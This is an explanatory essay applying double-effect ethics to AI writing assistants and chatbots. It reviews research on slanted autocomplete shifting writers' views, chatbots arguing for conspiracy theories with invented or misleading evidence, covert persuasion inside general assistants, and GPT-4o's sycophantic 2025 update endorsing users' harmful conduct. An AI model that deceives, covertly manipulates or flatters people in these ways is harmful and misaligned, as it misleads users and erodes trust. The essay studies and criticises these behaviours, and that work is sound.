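Many email programs and word processors now suggest how to continue a sentence. People use these tools for help with writing, not for advice on what to think. But if the suggestions favor one side of an issue, the writer's opinion may shift toward that side. The good effect is a finished text, and the possible bad effect is a change of opinion that the writer did not ask for.

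In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Those whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of this group said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided writers.

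Some of the same researchers took this further in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues). Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing without suggestions. People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

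In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier, so they could see whether it changed. The opinions of people who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted towards its position, while those of unaided writers did not.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift in their opinions. The researchers measured only short-term effects.

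### How the writing changes the writer

People given the list also got the AI's arguments, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci told Dolan about three other possibilities. Writers may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these.

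About 30 per cent of the assisted writers in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested text, yet the shift appeared among them too. They chose to accept nothing, so they may differ from other writers in ways the experiment did not control. But they could still have picked up an argument from the suggestions and put it in their own words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found signs of this when they reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, nearly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in a person's essay. The odds that it appeared in text the person had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high.

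Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Suggestions appeared when writers paused to think, and the writers stopped composing to decide whether they agreed. Those who accepted a suggestion often added examples from their own lives. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Writers felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not consider arguments the assistant never offered. The researchers link this to self-persuasion, the finding that arguments people develop themselves influence them more than arguments they hear from others. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish cause.

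Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a broader term, "belief offloading", for people handing over the work of forming a belief to an AI. It has three conditions: the person adopts the belief partly because of what the AI produced, then reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so over time. They contrast it with delegation, in which someone asks an AI to collect the arguments but still makes the decision. Offloading can be unintentional, and the person may still feel that the belief is entirely their own. The autocomplete experiments provide evidence for the first condition, and writing an essay arguably meets the second. The experiments provide no evidence on the third, because the researchers didn't check whether the new opinions lasted.

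A half-point shift in a writer's opinion on the death penalty may not harm the writer, since it is not a false belief and some of it may be ordinary learning from an argument the writer had not considered. The clearest harm is unearned confidence, because the writer has weighed only one side's case but believes the result is an independent judgement. The part of the shift beyond what reading the list alone would cause is the hardest to call learning.

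### The same slant by accident and by design

Suppose two assistants make identical suggestions against the death penalty. One picked up its slant in training, and nobody at the developer chose it. The other is a free writing tool whose operator, a campaign group, added a hidden instruction to produce the slant. The writer's experience is the same with both. The experiments resembled the second case, since the researchers added the slant deliberately, and most participants still thought the suggestions were balanced.

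There is less evidence about accidental slants. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models without adding any slant. They had 1,501 people in Britain write political paragraphs, then edit AI versions until these reflected their opinions. Other people who read the AI-assisted paragraphs judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

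In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. The corrected version said instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and left out "perhaps". In a separate experiment, where people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side.

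One team found that AI help made writers seem more extreme, while the other found that heavy use made essays more neutral. The teams used different tasks, and neither showed that the writers' own opinions changed. The claim that an accidental slant changes opinions is therefore an inference from experiments in which the slant was deliberate and much stronger.

If it does, the intention condition separates the two cases. The developer wants to produce useful text and would lose nothing if its users' opinions stayed the same. Once it has measured the slant, it foresees the shift but still does not intend it. The campaign group does intend the shift if its purpose is to win people over. In a fixed-outcome test, where all its users were certain to oppose the death penalty anyway, it would have no reason to keep the hidden instruction.

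The group also fails the means condition, because it relies on covertly shifting writers' opinions to achieve whatever good it hopes for. It fails the act condition too, because presenting a campaign tool as neutral writing help is deceptive, even though offering to finish someone's sentence is harmless in itself.

### Can an operator intend the writing but not the belief?

The campaign group might reply that it only wanted posts arguing against the death penalty to fill a public consultation, and did not care what the writers privately thought. On this account, the change in the writers' opinions is a side effect. The fixed-outcome test supports this defence. Even if those opinions were certain to shift anyway, the group would keep the instruction because it would still need the posts.

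As in the finasteride case, a critic can raise the problem of closeness and call this defence wordplay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two operations, the removal of a pregnant woman's cancerous womb and an abortion performed to save a woman's life. Traditional defenders of double effect say that the doctor intends the death of the fetus only in the abortion. Critics answer that the death could equally count as a regretted side effect in both cases, or as part of the means in both. Philosophers have not agreed on a principled way to separate the two cases.

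Writing an opinion and coming to hold it are easier to tell apart. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant shifted what people wrote by about 0.5 standard deviations, but shifted their later survey answers by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Debating coaches routinely have pupils write cases they don't believe. Similarly, an operator can intend people to write an opinion without intending them to hold it.

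However, the coach's pupils know they are arguing an assigned side, whereas the campaign group's users think they are giving their own views. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly kept a suggestion because they agreed with it, or at least did not disagree. If the group's users do the same, the group's plan depends on users agreeing with a suggestion when they accept it. The group then intends that agreement as a means, even if it does not care whether they still agree the next day. Only the lasting change of opinion can plausibly be a side effect.

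The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a version of double effect that makes the exact boundary less important. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose through their involvement. Harm that results from such involvement is harder to justify, even if the harm itself is of no use to the agent. The campaign group involves its users in this way because it needs them to put their names to its arguments, while the developer with the accidental slant has no such plan. Quinn's version would therefore require the group to show a greater benefit than the developer would have to, though it does not forbid the group's conduct outright. One objection is that this version covers too much. A soldier who dives on a grenade to shield others also involves himself directly in what kills him, and most people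 admire him for it.

### What minimising requires when warnings fail

The campaign group can meet the minimisation requirement by deleting its instruction. The developer has a harder task, because the simplest precaution, a warning, does not seem to work. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team warned people before and after, and "nothing helped". Röttger and colleagues tried pop-up notices, including one stating that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers had to acknowledge the notice twice, but they edited the AI's text no more often than before and were just as likely to prefer it to their own.

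*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings can work in other settings, where they reduced how much of an AI's bias people acquired from its recommendations. Perhaps a recommendation that might be wrong is easier to discount than an argument that is true but one-sided. Still, a developer that knows its warning has no effect cannot count it as reducing harm.

An assistant could also balance its suggestions, though the autocomplete experiments did not test this. Someone would have to decide what counts as balance, and giving both sides equal space on a factual question would mislead. Balanced suggestions might also push writers towards taking no side, which would be another change they did not ask for.

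Bhat and colleagues recommend offering several suggestions, because a single polished one can feel like the default. This would help only if the suggestions took different positions, and a model with a slant could easily produce five versions of the same opinion.

The assistant could also wait until the writer has a position before helping. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. The software in *Borrowed or kept?* hid the AI until participants had submitted a position and an outline of three to five points. Writing first probably helps, but it is not a complete solution. In the British experiments, the average distortion in how readers saw the writers was about 10 points when the models had only a numerical rating or bullet points to work from, and between 5 and 6 points when the models had the writer's full paragraph.

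*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that complete answers influenced people's writing more than outlines did. It also tested a live display of how closely a writer's text resembled the AI's, which participants used to decide when to paraphrase. Paraphrasing may protect their wording more than their opinions. One writer interviewed for *Reactive Writers* described the edited text as "the same ideas, but just written differently".

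Finally, the developer can change what the model produces. Röttger and colleagues first instructed the models to preserve the writer's position, which made no significant difference. They then had each model draft several paragraphs and used other models, trained on readers' ratings, to select the draft that distorted the writer's position least. Selecting drafts this way cut the added extremity by 54.6 per cent, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9 per cent. If Walzer is right that agents must give up some benefit to do less harm, a developer cannot reject such a fix merely because users like the distorted text better.

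These findings suggest that an assistant should wait for the writer to take a position before suggesting arguments, and that its developer should measure and reduce any remaining slant. The assistant could still complete a sentence whose direction is already clear.

### Weighing a small shift across millions of writers

Any slant left after these steps has to be proportionate to the good the assistant does. The time saved may be modest. In the 2023 experiment, assisted writers took about 31 per cent of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. The improvement in the writing may matter more, since readers in the British experiments found the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and much more informative. For one person writing one post, these benefits could justify a slight and perhaps temporary change of opinion.

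The same model may write with millions of people, though, and a small shift in each person's opinion can matter in a close vote. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change an election. In the 2023 experiment, the pro-social-media assistant raised the share of favourable answers by ten percentage points. An effect one-hundredth as large, spread over ten million writers, would still change 10,000 answers. This is only an illustration, since a survey answer is not a vote and the shift may fade. But Jakesch and colleagues argue that a single session could also understate the effect, because people use these tools repeatedly, others read what they write, and the resulting text may train later models.

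Readers matter too, because they bear some of the harm without getting any writing help. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs people wrote alone. The difference was 2.87 points for the most distorted paragraphs and was not significant for the least distorted.

Adding up the shifts in individual users' opinions also misses a harm to public debate. When millions of people have different prejudices, their errors partly cancel out, but a slant in one widely used model pushes them all the same way. Guingrich and colleagues call this loss of variety "algorithmic monoculture". A developer therefore cannot judge proportionality by the size of the effect on a typical user.

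According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Cataldo's factors for judging proportion include how far the harm depends on the act and how strong the duty to prevent it is. Both count against the developer. The shift depends on the assistant, since unaided writers' opinions did not change. The developer's duty to prevent it is strong because the developer is far better placed than any single user to detect a pattern across conversations.

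Mangan's four conditions do not specify who should do this weighing. Writers can accept a risk to their own opinions if they understand it, but they cannot accept it for their readers or for other voters. Writers' choices also may not reflect their considered wishes. In the British experiments, most writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme, yet they routinely approved text that did so. The developer has better information but a conflict of interest, because users prefer the distorted text.

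Jakesch and colleagues call for a broader democratic discussion of which opinions a well-designed model should produce. Until people agree on an answer, writers should decide what risks to take with their own opinions, and developers should publish their measurements of slant so that outsiders can challenge them. When the public is about to vote on an issue, a developer's private judgement that a shift is small enough should not settle the matter.

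## Chatbots that set out to change a belief

A chatbot built to argue people out of a belief is meant to change that belief, so its operator cannot claim, as the developer of a slanted writing assistant can, that it never wanted anyone's opinions to shift. Double effect does not excuse an effect the agent intends, but the operator needs an excuse only if the change is bad for the user. Someone who gives up a false belief after hearing good evidence against it has simply learned something. But a chatbot that talks someone into a false belief harms that person, and an operator who built it to do so fails the intention condition.

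A chatbot can pursue a good aim by lying, so a good aim alone does not make the conversation permissible. Whether it is permissible therefore depends mostly on the act condition. A practical advantage of this condition is that anyone with a transcript can check what the chatbot told people without knowing what anybody intended.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often thought that conspiracy theories meet deep needs and so resist counterevidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier counterevidence had been too weak or too general. They had 2,190 believers each discuss their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which offered tailored counterevidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

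In June 2026 *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and the journal is evaluating those results. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who says he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding therefore looks sound, though some exact figures may change.

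These chatbots seem to persuade mainly through evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of the conversation, and only the version in which the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did clearly worse than the standard one. Telling the AI to be brief cut its output from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably weakening the effect. It also doesn't seem to matter much whether people know they are talking to an AI, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations work even when people think the AI is a human.

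### Arguing for and against the same theory

The same method might work just as well to promote conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory.

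The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The third used the standard version with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth again allowed the chatbot to invent evidence and used four newer models, all of which now have successors. The table gives the average change in belief, in points, and the share of supporting claims that an automated fact-checker rated false when the chatbot was arguing for the theory.

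| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the average shifts in the two directions did not differ significantly, so arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average, though it produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

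GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, promoted the theory in only 21.4 per cent of the conversations in which it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and refused in 15.6 per cent. The people it was supposed to convince ended up 14 points less confident in the theory, and only 3.6 per cent of the model's claims were false.

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After people heard the case against a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it had much less effect. The largest rise, after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, was 8.8 points and fell just short of statistical significance. People were apparently more careful about what they would post than about what they privately believed.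 This matters for proportionality because a false belief acquired from a chatbot may spread less readily than the shift in private opinion suggests.

### Equal shifts, different acts

Two people in the second experiment could see their confidence move by 12 points in opposite directions, one after hearing mostly accurate evidence and the other after hearing inventions. The two conversations would score the same on a measure of influence, but they differ under the act condition, because offering someone true evidence is good or at least neutral, while presenting a falsehood as true is plausibly wrong whatever comes of it. Aquinas's rule that a teacher may never teach error supports this distinction.

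The rule also applies to chatbots on the right side of an argument. When the version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, 11.8 per cent of its supporting claims were false. Double effect's first condition rules out lying, even to free someone from a worse falsehood. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might defend a few such lies, but the third experiment weakens that case. When told to be accurate, GPT-4o talked people out of their theories about as well as before, so the lies had added little or nothing to its persuasiveness.

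However, not every false sentence is a wrongful assertion. A user may ask for the best case that the moon landing was a hoax in order to practise answering it, and a chatbot that writes one is not presenting the case as true. A chatbot may also present something false as true by honest mistake. No speaker can always be right, so a fair version of the rule would require the assistant to present as true only what the available evidence supports.

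Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that a language model cannot assert anything, because it does not mean anything by its words. Even if they are right, the participants took the sentences as statements of fact, and an operator who uses a model to produce such sentences is responsible for their content.

### Can a trained system keep to the truth?

The third experiment suggests that a system can largely meet this condition even without special training for it. One added instruction cut the share of false claims in favour of the theories from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. The chatbot made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation, so this still left roughly seven false ones in every ten conversations. GPT-5.2 did better even though its instructions explicitly permitted making things up. This shows that a developer can build in a tendency that holds up against an operator's wishes, though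 the other three models in the fourth experiment show that developers do not always do so.

When GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory truthfully, it made no real attempt to do so in 14.8 per cent of conversations, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for some of the improvement.

Checking a chatbot's claims is also practical. Costello and colleagues used software to split the chatbots' replies into separate claims. They then had Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a model with live web access, score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted scores below 40 as false. The model rated 95,707 claims from the first three experiments. Earlier research found that its ratings track those of professional fact-checkers, but Sonar Pro is also a model and could make the same mistakes as the chatbots.

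Conspiracy theories about events that have just happened are a harder case. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studies such theories, and *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can counter them before they become entrenched. Soon after an event, though, a fact-checker has few reliable sources, and the official account may turn out to be wrong.

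In the first three GPT-4o experiments and the later one, the fact-checker rated 91 per cent of participants' chosen theories as false, 2 per cent as true and the rest in between. An operator who tells a chatbot to argue against whatever conspiracy theory a user names will therefore sometimes make it argue against the truth. It would be safer to tell the chatbot to follow the evidence and let it concede when the user has a point.

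Users are poorly placed to do the checking themselves. In the first experiment, people rated the chatbot that promoted their theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. Their trust in AI also rose more with the promoting chatbot. They rated the two about equally unbiased.

Corrections can undo much of the damage. After the first experiment, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. This person's belief rose from 49 to 99 after the conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. But the second chatbot had the whole transcript, including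 the first one's instructions, and intervened within minutes, which is help that ordinary users don't have. A quick correction reduces the harm, which counts under proportionality, but telling the original falsehood still fails the act condition.

### True statements that mislead

GPT-4o sometimes promoted conspiracy theories even when told to be accurate. Belief still rose by 4.6 points on average, and when the model did try to persuade, it had 64 per cent of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues call its method paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot can do this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting two facts side by side so that they seem connected.

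Their figures suggest that ensuring each claim is accurate provides only weak protection. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly the average for all such conversations. A rule that covers only individual statements would allow many of these conversations.

An operator who misleads people this way still fails the intention condition, as the rival firm does in the finasteride case, but that may be hard to show without seeing the operator's instructions. The act condition therefore needs to cover the argument as well as the sentences in it. An assistant should not use true statements to argue for a conclusion that the evidence as a whole does not support.

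This wider rule is harder to apply, because a checker has to judge what was left out. The checker could have a second model add the most important missing facts to the transcript. If readers of the fuller version reach a very different conclusion, the original was probably misleading. The method would need limits, since every short answer omits something, and that alone doesn't make it slanted. It would also fail where experts disagree about the conclusion.

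### Hidden argument with a small effect

In all these experiments, people knew they were discussing a conspiracy theory. An operator could instead hide the argument in an assistant that people use for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

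Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The comparison may overstate the open conversation's advantage, because such effects fade and the open conversation came at the end. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of political conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of Kalla's open conversation faded at that rate, it would still be about four times that of the hidden argument.

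The difference is probably due to exposure. People rarely ask an assistant about economic policy, so the hidden chatbot probably had few chances to argue. Slanted writing suggestions shifted opinions more, and they reached people while they were writing about the subject. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

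Such a small effect makes concealment matter somewhat less for proportionality, because a tiny shift does little harm to most users. But the failure of most of its arguments does not excuse a campaign that hides them in an assistant, just as missing the target does not excuse a terror bomber.

Concealment also makes the act itself worse. Users who know that a chatbot is arguing with them can look for the other side's case, change the subject or stop using it. Hiding the argument takes those options away, and it helps the persuader mainly by reaching people who would have declined an open debate. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts argued with people on Reddit. The secrecy caused an outcry, and the experiment ended early.

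Users of a general assistant do not expect it to have undisclosed sales aims, as customers do with shop assistants. A defender could answer that undisclosed aims are everywhere, since shop assistants do not announce that they would like to sell the expensive model, but customers already know this and so are not deceived. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested hidden promotion by having 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or a conversational AI, without telling them that some of the books were promoted. If such promotion became common and well known, it might deceive people less, but they would also have less reason to trust the assistant's advice.

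### Teaching a moral outlook

A rule about truth gives little guidance when the chatbot is changing someone's values. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles, under which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. They gave another version utilitarian principles, under which the right act is the one with the best overall results. (A strict utilitarian would reject double effect, because the agent's aim does not change the results.)

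In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. A harmful act would bring about a greater good in half of the dilemmas but not in the other half. Comparing a person's answers to the two kinds gives separate scores for deontological and utilitarian thinking.

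Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Right after the conversations, the group with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on deontological thinking and 0.98 lower on utilitarian thinking. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay and take it as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments. That reading is generous, because the first gap shrank by about two-fifths. People were also judging dilemmas they had already discussed, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

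The second experiment is better evidence that the change can spread. The researchers asked 274 American participants, including a control group that had worked through the dilemmas alone, about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. They estimated that the increase in deontological thinking made people less likely to vote for each of the 11. For compulsory vaccination, it lowered the intention to vote in favour by an estimated 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. These estimates are of an indirect effect, in which the chatbot changes a person's moral outlook and that outlook changes how they intend to vote, and they rely partly on correlations between people's outlooks and their policy views.

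An outsider can check a factual correction more easily than a change in values. A fact-checker can investigate whether an aircraft sprayed chemicals, but cannot look up whether it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save five. Even philosophers who think moral claims can be true have no agreed way of testing them. An assistant could therefore follow the rule about assertion perfectly and still change its users' moral views considerably.

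A change of values is not obviously a bad effect either. People revise their moral views after talking to friends or reading novels, and often think they are better for it. The clearer harm is that users lose the chance to weigh alternatives if a chatbot presents one outlook in dilemma after dilemma, as though no serious person held another. On questions of value, the act condition should therefore require an assistant to give its reasons openly and acknowledge the main rival view.

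Lyu and colleagues warn of "moral engineering", in which principles meant to restrain a model also reshape its users. A developer that gives its model principles only to stop it doing harm may foresee this effect but does not intend it, like the developer whose writing assistant picked up a slant by accident. Double effect could permit this if the developer keeps the side effect small, for example by training the model to decline harmful requests without lecturing. A developer that wants its users to share its morality intends the change, and has to defend the change itself as good for people who may reasonably disagree.

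### What the user agreed to

A final defence of deliberate persuasion is that the user chose to have the conversation. Consent has some moral weight. A person who asks a chatbot to argue them out of a belief has invited the attempt, and it would be patronising to refuse because it might succeed.

But someone who agrees to hear an argument has not thereby agreed to be deceived. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. The researchers still corrected the false claims before anyone who had heard the case for a theory left. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On that view, joining a debate can amount to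 consent to persuasion, but it doesn't permit the chatbot to make up evidence.

*Just the Facts* suggests that a warning does little to protect people from persuasion, since telling them that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. This need not undermine their consent, because good evidence ought to persuade people whether or not they have been warned. But invented evidence can persuade them too, so their consent protects them only if the chatbot keeps to the truth.

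The chatbot and the user are also unevenly matched. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) paired people with an AI or a human persuader without telling them which, and Tadepalli reports that the AIs moved opinions about five points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote about 120 words per conversation and the chatbots wrote about 2,580, an amount few people can check as they read.

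*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with people about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who thought it was a person, and were more readily persuaded. Many saw no point in arguing because they assumed that an AI's position was fixed. Boissin found that it makes little difference whether people take the AI for a human, but that finding concerned conspiracy theories, where there are facts to weigh. Whether people think they are talking to an AI may matter more on questions of taste or value.

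Consent also covers only what a person could reasonably expect. People who agree to discuss a moral dilemma have not agreed to a change in how they might vote on vaccination, and they are unlikely to expect one. An assistant that intends to persuade should therefore ask first, say which side it will take, invite objections, and make clear that it will concede good ones.

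## Flattery learned from user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot can mislead people about themselves even when nobody has told it to persuade them of anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it praised users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise users more than the facts support. OpenAI did not intend this. It had trained the model to do more of what users approved of, and people often approve of being told they are right.

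### What the update changed

OpenAI trains its models with a score that combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour more agreeable replies. The update also included other changes, such as one to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reported no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

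OpenAI says that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone posing as a person with an eating disorder.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured it. The new version did well on the tests that OpenAI ran, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the users' approval and released the update, a decision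 it later described as the wrong call.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, a trial that measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI overrode their evidence.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

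OpenAI has since promised to block a release over problems such as deception even when user trials look good. Earlier the same week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would work if people came to regret being flattered, but they may not.

### What flattery does to the person flattered

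*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 per cent (apparently meaning percentage points) more often on average. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. A third set of prompts described harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed it 47 per cent of the time.

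In one of the Reddit cases, quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

These rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the harmful conduct, a typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 descriptions, which suggests that it explicitly endorsed the conduct in about a tenth of all its replies. That is much lower than the headline figure, but still a lot of approval for forgery and lying.

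Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such endorsements affect those who receive them. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or critical chatbot over eight rounds.

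People who received flattery rated themselves more in the right than people who received criticism. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. The flattered participants were also less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the criticised group.

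People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them between 9 and 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the source more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to come back with similar questions. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". When they were told that a reply came from an AI and not a person, they trusted it less, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. If flattered users want to return, training for long-term satisfaction could also produce a flattering model.

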